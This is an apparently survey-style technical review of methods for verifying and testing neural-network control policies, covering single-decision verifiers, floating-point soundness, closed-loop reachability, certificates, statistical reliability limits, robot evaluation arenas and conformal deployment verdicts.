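The 2026 competition had 13 tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) again list α,β-CROWN first, followed by Vibecheck from Stony Brook University, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The competition also introduced a new version of its specification language, which can express properties that involve several networks. With the old version, anyone verifying a controller together with a model of its surroundings had to merge them into one large network first.

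### Finding all the unsafe inputs

One counterexample proves that a policy can fail but doesn't show how widely. Some methods therefore compute the whole set of inputs in X that lead to Y. This is harder than finding one such input or proving that none exists. Marzari and colleagues classify computing the set exactly as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

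Their survey compares several methods on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network. An exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which combines inner and outer estimates of the set, found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds with no error. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, found 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent. On a harder task, in which one aircraft has to rejoin another in formation, RF-ProVe covered 90.1 per cent in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3 per cent, while PREMAP covered 78.7 per cent in 656 seconds.

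"No error" here means that PREMAP lists no safe input as unsafe, but it still leaves out 9.2 per cent of the unsafe region. This estimate is good enough for choosing where to collect more training data. A component that blocks the policy in dangerous situations would need the opposite guarantee, an outer estimate that contains every unsafe input and perhaps some safe ones. Methods for this exist, but Marzari and colleagues report that they scale poorly to large policies.

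The policy's failure rate depends on how often it enters the unsafe region, so the region's size does not give that rate. If 1 per cent of X is unsafe by volume, the policy might fail in far more or far fewer than 1 per cent of its decisions. To use the result to decide whether to rely on the policy, an engineer also needs to know the distribution of situations in operation.

### Images, attention and memory

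ACAS Xu is a convenient case because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "intruder closer than 2,000 feet" as an inequality. A driving policy that works from a camera receives thousands of brightness values, and no known set of inequalities describes all images of a pedestrian stepping into the road. Verifiers therefore usually prove a narrower claim, that the output for one photograph stays correct as long as no brightness value changes by more than a small amount, such as 1/255 of the full range. The proof does not cover images that differ by more than that, as a photograph of another pedestrian would.

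Another approach places an image generator in front of the policy. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two variables that control how the generator renders the surroundings. X is then a small box in four dimensions, and α,β-CROWN solved all 60 instances. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show by testing that real taxiways look like its output.

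Transformers, which underlie most vision-language-action models, cause different difficulties. Their attention layers multiply computed quantities together, so fixing the states of the ReLUs no longer makes the network linear. Designers shrank the vision transformers in the 2025 competition to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the best tool still solved only 62.5 per cent of the instances. Vision-language-action models often have billions of weights, tens of thousands of times more than the competition networks, and their specifications would also have to cover verbal instructions.

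A recurrent policy carries a memory from one decision to the next, so its action depends on that memory as well as on the current observation. As Marzari and colleagues explain, verifying such a policy therefore requires determining which memory states can arise. If the verifier includes states that cannot arise, it may report a counterexample that no real history could produce. Computing the exact set of states would require following the policy through every possible history, and the number of histories grows very quickly with their length.

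### Real numbers and running programs

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. The exact function never decreases as x grows, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could therefore prove that the output never falls, even though the program's output sometimes does.

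Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. The order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program. They prove that interval methods and their symbolic refinements can correctly bound the exact output yet fail to bound the deployed program's output. They tested eight well-known verifiers and found none practically sound. Jia and Rinard had earlier shown cases in which two verifiers' proofs did not hold for the running network, in *Exploiting Verified Neural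 Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).

How worrying this is depends on where the network came from. Szász and colleagues designed their test networks to behave differently in different computing environments, so the result matters most to a buyer who has reason to distrust the supplier. In a network from ordinary training, rounding errors are usually tiny, so a proof with a margin of 0.15 would very likely still hold, but one with a margin of 0.0000001 might not. To be certain, engineers have to bound the rounding error for their own network on their own machine.

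Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a practically sound verifier could exist, though they do not offer one. If the deployed program always performs its operations in the same known order, a bound-propagation tool can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds will hold for the program. A small network on a simple avionics processor could plausibly meet this condition, but it would be harder to meet with a large network on a graphics processor. Another option is to verify the program code directly, but the tools are weak. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code and found that, on average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts in 11 per cent of cases and wrong ones in 3 per cent. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

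The organisers of VNN-COMP, several of whom build verifiers, have seen this problem in the competition's results. In 2025, they found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026, they specified a single software version for checking counterexamples. A counterexample whose output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation. PyRAT's developers say that their tool maintains floating-point soundness. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but by their argument any such claim must specify the precision and order of operations for which it holds.

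## Proofs about behaviour over time

A policy can make a defensible choice at every step and still cause a collision. Suppose an engineer has proved that a collision-avoidance network always orders a turn when an intruder is close and straight ahead. If the network orders a left turn one second and a right turn the next, both orders satisfy the property, yet the aircraft flies almost straight ahead. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a policy that is robust at every step can still violate a safety requirement because small errors add up over a long run.

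A proof about behaviour over time therefore has to cover the policy and its environment together. Let F(s, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. Each starting state s₀ then leads to a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, where

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

The closed loop is safe if no path leads from an initial state to an unsafe one. If the environment can respond in several ways, this has to hold for every response. Vinzent and Hoffmann call verifying this behaviour "the ultimate solution" for gaining trust in a neural policy. They warn that it may be very hard, because even one decision is difficult to analyse and the huge number of states adds to the difficulty.

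The Racetrack car that never moves would again satisfy a requirement that covers only safety. Engineers can state fuller requirements in temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula □¬crash ∧ ◇goal requires a car never to crash and eventually to reach the goal. Signal Temporal Logic adds time limits, so an engineer can require the car to reach the goal within five seconds. It is one of the languages that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

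### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe in closed loop but found near-collisions, even under favourable conditions. Their model assumes that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each path starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range. A path is unsafe if it reaches a near-collision, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

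There are infinitely many possible encounters, so Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to the network. In their coarsest version, positions fall into cells 500 feet wide, speeds into bands of 100 feet per second and headings into bands of 1.5 degrees. All states in a cell give the network the same input, so running the network once gives its output for the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or type, provided the state has few dimensions.

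They then searched backwards from the near-collisions:

1. Take a small block of near-collision states together with the advisory that led into it, such as "weak right".
2. Compute every state one second earlier from which a weak right turn leads into the block.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and discard the ones where they would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the block is unreachable. If some of them have the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, an unsafe path exists.

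The search is exact for the rounded system. Even with 1,267,200 blocks to cover, it usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. Rounding might have created these paths, so Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, and those networks also failed.

In one of these encounters, the avoidance system causes the near-collision. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path. Judging by the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, the aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. But when they are still 54,540 feet apart, the network commands a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, through nearly 90 degrees and back into the intruder's path, until the aircraft are about 250 feet apart. Developers usually judge such systems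 by how much they reduce near-collisions in simulation. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Another path, with an intruder at only 390 feet per second, ends in a near-collision after 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that moment, the number that encodes the intruder's direction jumps between −180 and 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think the likely cause is this jump, which changes the network's input even though the physical situation has hardly changed.

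Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and made the rounding finer. They proved the rounded system safe under these conditions, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found a path on which the original networks let the aircraft come within 498.5 feet of each other, just under the limit.

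Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million encounters drawn evenly from the operating range, with the aircraft at different altitudes. In those that ended in a near-collision, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second.

The proof for fast aircraft has two limitations. It holds only for the rounded system, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would also have to install the rounding, which would probably reduce performance slightly. It also checks the distance only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. Neither limitation affects the counterexamples, which are concrete paths of the original networks.

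### Following the system forwards

Forward reachability starts from a set of initial states. It bounds the actions the policy can choose in that set and uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could occupy at the next decision. The calculation then repeats from the new set. If neither these sets nor those enclosing the states between decisions overlap the unsafe region, the closed loop is safe for the period covered. As with bounds on a single decision, an overlap is inconclusive.

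The enclosures can grow even while the real system settles down. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the policy corrects half of that distance at each step:

x′ = x + u, with u = −x/2.

If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and within 0.001 of zero after ten. A simple interval method calculates that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the ranges of x and u as if they were unrelated. Its bounds on x are therefore −1.5 and 1.5 after one step and about −58 and 58 after ten.

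Symbolic bounds, which also help with single decisions, cancel this error, and splitting the initial set reduces it. But with a neural network and nonlinear equations of motion, some error usually remains at each step. Marzari and colleagues note that the enclosures become more conservative as the time horizon grows.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition", shows how far these tools have come. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools fared on 12 closed loops with neural-network controllers. No network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The following selection gives the time each of three tools needed for a proof:

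| Closed loop | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | smaller initial set only |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | smaller initial set only | no proof | no result |
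| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no result | smaller initial set only |

The quadrotor, with 12 state variables, is the largest closed loop that any of the tools verified. The proof covers five seconds of flight, starting from positions and speeds within 0.4 of zero in each direction. CROWN-Reach had to split this starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach produced a proof only after its users narrowed each of the six starting ranges by a factor of 100, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

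Frequent decisions can make a proof harder. The cart's policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of balancing take 500 decisions, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most of the tools fail because of the error added at each one. A policy that reacts faster may well be safer on the road but harder to prove safe. The docking problem has only 40 decisions and fairly simple equations, but its safety requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target, is nonlinear in the spacecraft's position and velocity coordinates. CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", even though simulated dockings look stable.

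The way a network is trained can make it faster to verify. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, the developers trained one network on single states, as is usual, and another on whole sets of possible states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first.

Progress on these problems has slowed. In 2026, the four tools solved essentially the same instances as in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), though JuliaReach was two to four times faster on several of them. Closed-loop tools remain far behind verifiers of single decisions, which can handle some networks with over a hundred million parameters.

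### Grouping states by predicates

Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent and Hoffmann tried on Racetrack, suits problems whose states consist of whole numbers and whose policies choose from a short list of actions. A predicate is a statement about the state, such as "x ≥ 9". The method groups together states that satisfy the same chosen predicates. For groups A and B and an action a, a solver checks whether A contains a state in which the policy chooses a and from which a can lead into B. If it does, the method draws an arrow from A to B. Every real path follows a chain of arrows, so the policy is safe if no chain connects a group containing an initial state to a group containing an unsafe state.

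Suppose a car moves along cells numbered 0 to 9, starting at 0 and crashing at 9. Its policy moves it forward one cell from cells 0 to 5, stops it at 6 and 7, and mistakenly moves it forward from 8. The single predicate x ≥ 9 divides the cells into two groups, cells 0 to 8 and cell 9. The solver finds the mistake at cell 8 and draws an arrow from the first group to the crash.

This chain is spurious, because a car at cell 0 cannot reach cell 9 in one move. To remove it, the method traces the crash condition back through one forward move, which gives a new predicate, x ≥ 8. Cells 0 to 7 now form their own group, and the solver finds no move out of it because the policy stops at 7. The policy is therefore safe when the car starts at cell 0, even though its decision at cell 8 is wrong. A method that checked each cell's decision separately would have counted that decision as a failure.

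In the first experiments, people had to choose the predicates by hand, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises the extra work this involves. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice by refining the groups after each spurious chain, as in the example. A chain can also be spurious because the policy chooses a different action in the state the system actually reaches, although it chooses the required action elsewhere in the same group. The method can then add predicates that separate the two states. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) refines the method further by choosing predicates to suit the policy.

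The running time depends largely on the number of predicates. With few predicates, each group covers a large region, and each question about the network takes the solver a long time. With many, there can be too many questions, because n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ groups. Vinzent and colleagues describe a "sweetspot" between these extremes, outside which the method is often infeasible. The method's main advantage is that each question involves only one copy of the network. Searching for an unsafe path of 20 decisions all at once requires a formula with 20 copies.

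In the 2023 experiments on automated refinement, this was the only approach that proved any policies safe, though the general-purpose model checker nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths. The implementation handles only ReLU networks. A proof holds only for the initial states that the engineer specified, so starting the car from cell 8 would require a new analysis.

Dividing the states into cells can also produce a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies this idea to a network that issues advisories telling an aircraft to climb or descend. For each cell, a verifier finds every advisory the network might issue there. The method then calculates the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe cell, assuming the network could issue any of them. An engineer could use this cautious estimate of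 the failure rate to decide whether to rely on the network, as long as the probabilities assigned to the aircraft's movements are right.

### Certificates

A certificate proves something about all future behaviour without following the system through its states. It assigns a number to each state in such a way that a single step can never change the number in the wrong direction. For safety, engineers use a barrier certificate, a function B with these properties:

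- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(F(s, π(s))) ≤ 0.

A path starts where B is at most zero, and every step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

Take a Racetrack car travelling at v cells per step towards a wall, with d free cells ahead. If braking always works, the car needs v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop. A suitable barrier is

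B = v(v − 1)/2 − d.

At three cells per step with three free cells ahead, B is 0. Braking leaves B unchanged, keeping speed adds v to it, and accelerating adds 2v + 1. The policy therefore meets the third condition if it keeps its speed only where B + v ≤ 0, accelerates only where B + 2v + 1 ≤ 0, and otherwise brakes. A network verifier can check each of these requirements because each concerns a single decision, and together they rule out a crash at any future time.

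A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state s*. It must satisfy

V(s*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 and V(F(s, π(s))) < V(s) for every other state s.

V behaves like energy that the system keeps losing, and under mild conditions the state approaches s*. For the vehicle that halves its distance from the centre of the lane, V(x) = x² works because each step divides it by four. This proves that the vehicle settles, which the interval method could not do.

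Finding the function is the hard part. Engineers can derive one by hand for some simple machines, but for a neural policy they often train a second network to act as the certificate. Training adjusts that network on sampled states, so the conditions may fail between the samples. A verifier then has to check the conditions for all states, analysing the policy, the certificate and the equations of motion together. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. A failed check doesn't prove the policy unsafe, because the certificate may be badly trained. A learned certificate that passes still gives a guarantee with no time limit. Engineers can also use a barrier during operation to reject actions that would make B positive.

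### The gap between the model and the world

All these proofs are about F, a set of equations or rules that someone wrote down. If the real aircraft or road behaves differently from F, the conclusion may be false even though the proof contains no error.

Small changes to F can reverse the result. On the slippery version of Racetrack, where braking sometimes fails, a car with B = 0 may fail to stop, so the barrier no longer proves anything. The ARCH-COMP problems include VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that orders climbs and descents. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA and CROWN-Reach proved one set of encounters safe assuming the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found violations in the same encounters assuming the pilot picks the worst one.

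The timing of decisions can matter just as much. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it acts 20 times a second. A fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously, and in that model the same network fails.

Evidence that the model is accurate has to come from outside the proof. Engineers can measure an aircraft's turn rate in flight, time its sensors and actuators, and compare predicted paths with recorded ones. They can also build the remaining uncertainty into F, for instance by allowing any turn rate between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees per second. The proof then covers every aircraft within those bounds, but the sets of possible states grow and the tools may no longer be able to complete the proof. Bak and Tran compare their work with an earlier method that can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. It needed 227 processor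 hours to analyse a simpler avoidance system with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran's idealised analysis took about a minute at the same speeds.

Idealised models are better at exposing failures than at establishing safety. If a policy steers into an intruder even when sensors are perfect and commands are followed instantly, adding noise and delay is unlikely to fix the problem. However, a proof of safety under the same ideal conditions does not show that the policy would remain safe with noise and delay.

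Such a proof is still useful because it identifies the assumptions that engineers need to watch, which a good test record does not. If the proof assumes the intruder flies straight, a monitor can check whether the intruder is turning, and a fallback can take over if it is. If a near-collision happens anyway, investigators know that either an assumption failed or the proof was wrong.

The list may be incomplete because some assumptions appear only in the equations. Bak and Tran list five, including perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, but their equations also model only one intruder, while ACAS Xu may have to handle 30. Other assumptions are hard to check before the deadline. For example, a monitor can detect a pilot's slow response only after some of the time for responding has passed.

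## Estimating failure rates from trials

Unlike a proof about a closed loop, a trial on the real machine does not depend on equations that describe the machine correctly. Someone runs the policy repeatedly and records whether it met its specification each time. Estimating the failure rate from these results is difficult, especially when the policy is good and no failures were recorded.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

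(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a policy completes 100 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 trials if one of them fails.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes how reliably the test rejects bad policies. A policy that fails more than once in a thousand trials on average has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. This does not mean that a policy that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If every policy from a supplier fails once in 500 trials on average, about one in 400 will pass, and all of those will have a failure rate above one in a thousand.

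The formula also requires independent trials. Ten thousand decisions in one drive share a road, a light level and a camera calibration, so a trial should usually be a whole run, and even whole runs can be correlated. Suppose a laboratory does 3,000 runs in 30 sessions of 100, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.1. By the usual correction for clustered samples, these runs provide only about as much information as 275 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 1.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

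### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers have traditionally asked for life-critical systems to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion per hour by the 3/n rule requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. Their example allows one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would shorten the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

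They also examined two apparent shortcuts. One, a reliability growth model, extrapolates from the failures that programmers have found and fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

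The other shortcut is to take a majority vote among three separately written programs. If each fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence predicts. Showing that shared errors are rare enough would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. The problem is probably worse for learned policies, since three networks trained on the same demonstrations are all missing the same situations from their training data.

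One reply is that computers can now run the trials. A thousand machines that each simulate a thousand times faster than real time would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could speed up real-time systems much, because such systems tend to use all of their computer's capacity. That objection has weakened, because a network small enough for old avionics runs much faster on a modern machine. The more serious problem is that the resulting limit describes the simulator. For the real machine,

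real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of false successes,

where a false success is a run that succeeds in simulation and would fail in reality. Suppose engineers repeat 300 simulated runs on the real machine and find no false success. By the 3/n rule, the second term could still be 1 per cent, and no amount of further simulation will reduce it. Only more real runs can, or good physical reasons to trust the simulator in the cases that nobody repeated.

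Another reply is to use prior knowledge. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a policy has no fault, and believe that a faulty one would fail once in 1,000 trials. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of a fault drops from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if a faulty policy would fail only once in ten million trials, the chance stays at almost exactly 10 per cent after the same 3,000 trials. The conclusion then depends on the engineers' initial opinion, which they need to be able to defend.

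Evidence about a policy's design can reduce what trials have to cover. Suppose a proof covers every situation except some that arise once in a million hours. The policy would then need only 2,995 trials without failure in those situations to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. But the engineers must be able to reproduce the situations realistically, and establishing the once-in-a-million-hours figure would itself take about three million hours of observation. Butler and Finelli could accept this argument, since they conclude that claims of extreme reliability need reasoning beyond experiment.

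*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Trials are still a good way to measure failure rates of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and many learned policies have not yet reached rates that low.

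### Sampling a policy in a known model

Racetrack has exact rules, so a simulator can reproduce the game perfectly. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues used Racetrack to introduce a sampling method in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). They gave a fuller account in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022).

Once a trained network chooses the action in every state of a Markov decision process, only chance decides what happens next, and the process becomes a Markov chain. A program can then simulate runs of the chain and count how many end in a crash. If q is the true crash probability and q′ the observed fraction, Gros and colleagues require that

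P(|q′ − q| > 0.01) < 0.05.

With the Okamoto bound, one of the statistical methods in the software, 18,445 runs are enough. That number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, and the program can run without access to the network's weights. Proof methods that search the whole state space require the weights, and the computation they require depends on the number of states.

The tested networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and each attempt to accelerate or brake failed with probability 0.2. The program started the car at rest from every cell of a map and coloured each cell by the result. The best network's crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on a small map, but above 0.5 over significant areas of two larger maps.

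Some crashes on a slippery track are unavoidable, so Gros and colleagues also computed the best achievable result with an exhaustive method, which is possible on maps of moderate size. In a stress test, they raised each action's chance of failure to 0.5. The network then matched the best possible policy only near the goal line, and much of its failure elsewhere was avoidable.

The maps also showed faults in two networks that looked acceptable by average reward, the usual measure of training progress. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, one network's average reward rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal dropped below 0.25 in an area near the start. The other, which had always started training from the start line, happened to find the goal by the lower route around a ring-shaped track and never learned to drive the upper one.

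The method scaled well to larger maps. On versions of one map with up to almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per starting cell hardly grew, and the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map. Policies of middling quality took longest to assess because their outcomes vary most. An error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish a crash rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. Under the Okamoto bound, making the error a hundred times smaller requires ten thousand times as many runs.

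Other researchers have applied the same idea to machines with continuous motion. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) checks learned controllers for a car on a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds the sampling into training. Whenever a sampled scenario violates a constraint, the method adds it to the training set and then tests the improved policy on new scenarios. Training then moves to a larger set of starting states. For a simulated quadrotor, the final set was 224 times as large as the set covered by a mathematical certificate, and for a pole balanced on a cart it was about six times as large. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the certificate excludes every failure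 within its model, while sampling only limits how often failures occur.

Curcio and colleagues draw new scenarios after each repair because once developers retrain a policy on a test it failed, passing that test is weak evidence of how the policy will perform in other scenarios.

### Trials on real robots

There is no exact model of a robot arm tidying a kitchen, so developers test the arm physically. A person has to set up, run and reset each trial, so the number of trials is often small. If an arm succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 46 to 88 per cent. An experimenter needs about 290 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

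Comparing policies in matched pairs makes better use of the trials. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven general-purpose policies on the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a server picked two policies at random and hid their identities, so evaluators could not favour their own university's policy. The evaluator chose a scene and an instruction, ran both policies from closely matched starting conditions, scored each from 0 to 100 for progress, and stated a preference.

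The evaluators made 612 such comparisons. The standard way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a score θ and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA)).

When one policy scores 1 point higher than another, evaluators prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of different groups of tasks, because a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies gives little information about which is better. As a reference, they ran every policy on every task, and the whole project took 4,284 runs. The ranking from scattered comparisons was closer to this reference than a ranking from the same number of conventional test runs at a single site.

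*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, found that rankings depend heavily on the robot. It collected 5,699 blind comparisons of five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI agents, using four kinds of robot at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. The general-purpose agents did about as well as the specialised models, but no system completed open-ended tasks reliably. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare gave about 90 per cent agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, whereas random pairing took around 1,000.

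The same project ran a more controlled experiment on 20 fixed tasks. Every vision-language-action model trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task, and evaluators applied the same starting conditions, time limits and success criteria. The models' rankings agreed only weakly across robots, with a Kendall's W of 0.24 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). A model's rank in the open comparisons also poorly predicted its rank after this training. A general ranking is therefore of little use for choosing a policy for a particular robot and job.

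Rankings also omit the failure rate, which people need to know when deciding whether to rely on a policy. Two policies can be far apart in score whether both succeed nine times in ten or both almost always fail. On the humanoid robot, the models' average progress ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 per cent, but none completed any of the five tasks, so even the best had a failure rate of 100 per cent.

### Trials inside a generated world

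A world model is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras would record after each action. A policy can act on this generated video as if it were real, so a developer can run many trials without a robot. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes two such systems. In VeoEval, policies act inside a simulator based on the video generator Veo, under conditions that are ordinary, unfamiliar or chosen to provoke failure. A person judges whether each generated run succeeds. In GigaWorld-1, people rate generated runs on a four-level scale, and a vision-language model learns to imitate their ratings so that it can rate far more runs than anyone could watch.

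Both depend on what Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation, which means that a generated run ends in success exactly when the real one would have. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 per cent of real trials, but the world model turns a quarter of its failures into successes. Its measured success rate is then 70 per cent. If the world model turned a quarter of every policy's failures into successes, the ranking of the policies would not change. But if it showed an object as firmly held whenever the gripper was nearby, it would favour policies with a careless grip, and the ranking would be wrong as well.

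A world model that wrongly shows failures makes a reliable policy look worse than it is. If a policy fails once in 1,000 real runs and the world model wrongly shows a dropped object in 1 per cent of the successful ones, the measured failure rate is about 1.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the world model's errors. World models are therefore better suited to comparing policies that fail often than to showing that a policy rarely fails.

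A person who watches only the generated video can judge whether it looks plausible, but cannot know how the real run would have ended. Finding out requires running the same policy from the same starting point on a real robot, enough times to bound how often the generated and real outcomes disagree. GigaWorld-1's scale is also ambiguous because it combines task success with video realism, so a low rating could mean a poor policy or an unrealistic video.

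### Conformal prediction and deployment verdicts

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to the output of any predictor, however the predictor works. Suppose a network predicts how much clearance a robot will leave around an obstacle. Engineers run it on 99 cases with known outcomes, record how much it overestimated the clearance in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th is 0.4 metres, they subtract 0.4 metres from every later prediction. There is then at least a 95 per cent chance that the true clearance in the next case will be no less than the corrected prediction.

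The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that any order of them would have been equally likely. It also holds only on average, so the corrected prediction might hold in 99 per cent of cases in good light and 60 per cent in poor light, provided poor light is rare. Using the method in closed loop can break exchangeability, because a robot that keeps further away when the prediction is low will meet different cases from those used to set the margin.

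Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, apply the idea to whole policies. For each policy, a search looks for the boundary between conditions it can handle and conditions it can't, and a second network uses the results to predict a risk p̂. A set of 500 other policies with known failure rates supplies the conformal margin m. With a maximum acceptable failure rate of 5 per cent, the verdict is

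- deploy if p̂ + m ≤ 0.05,
- do not deploy if p̂ > 0.05,
- abstain otherwise, and leave a conventional controller in charge.

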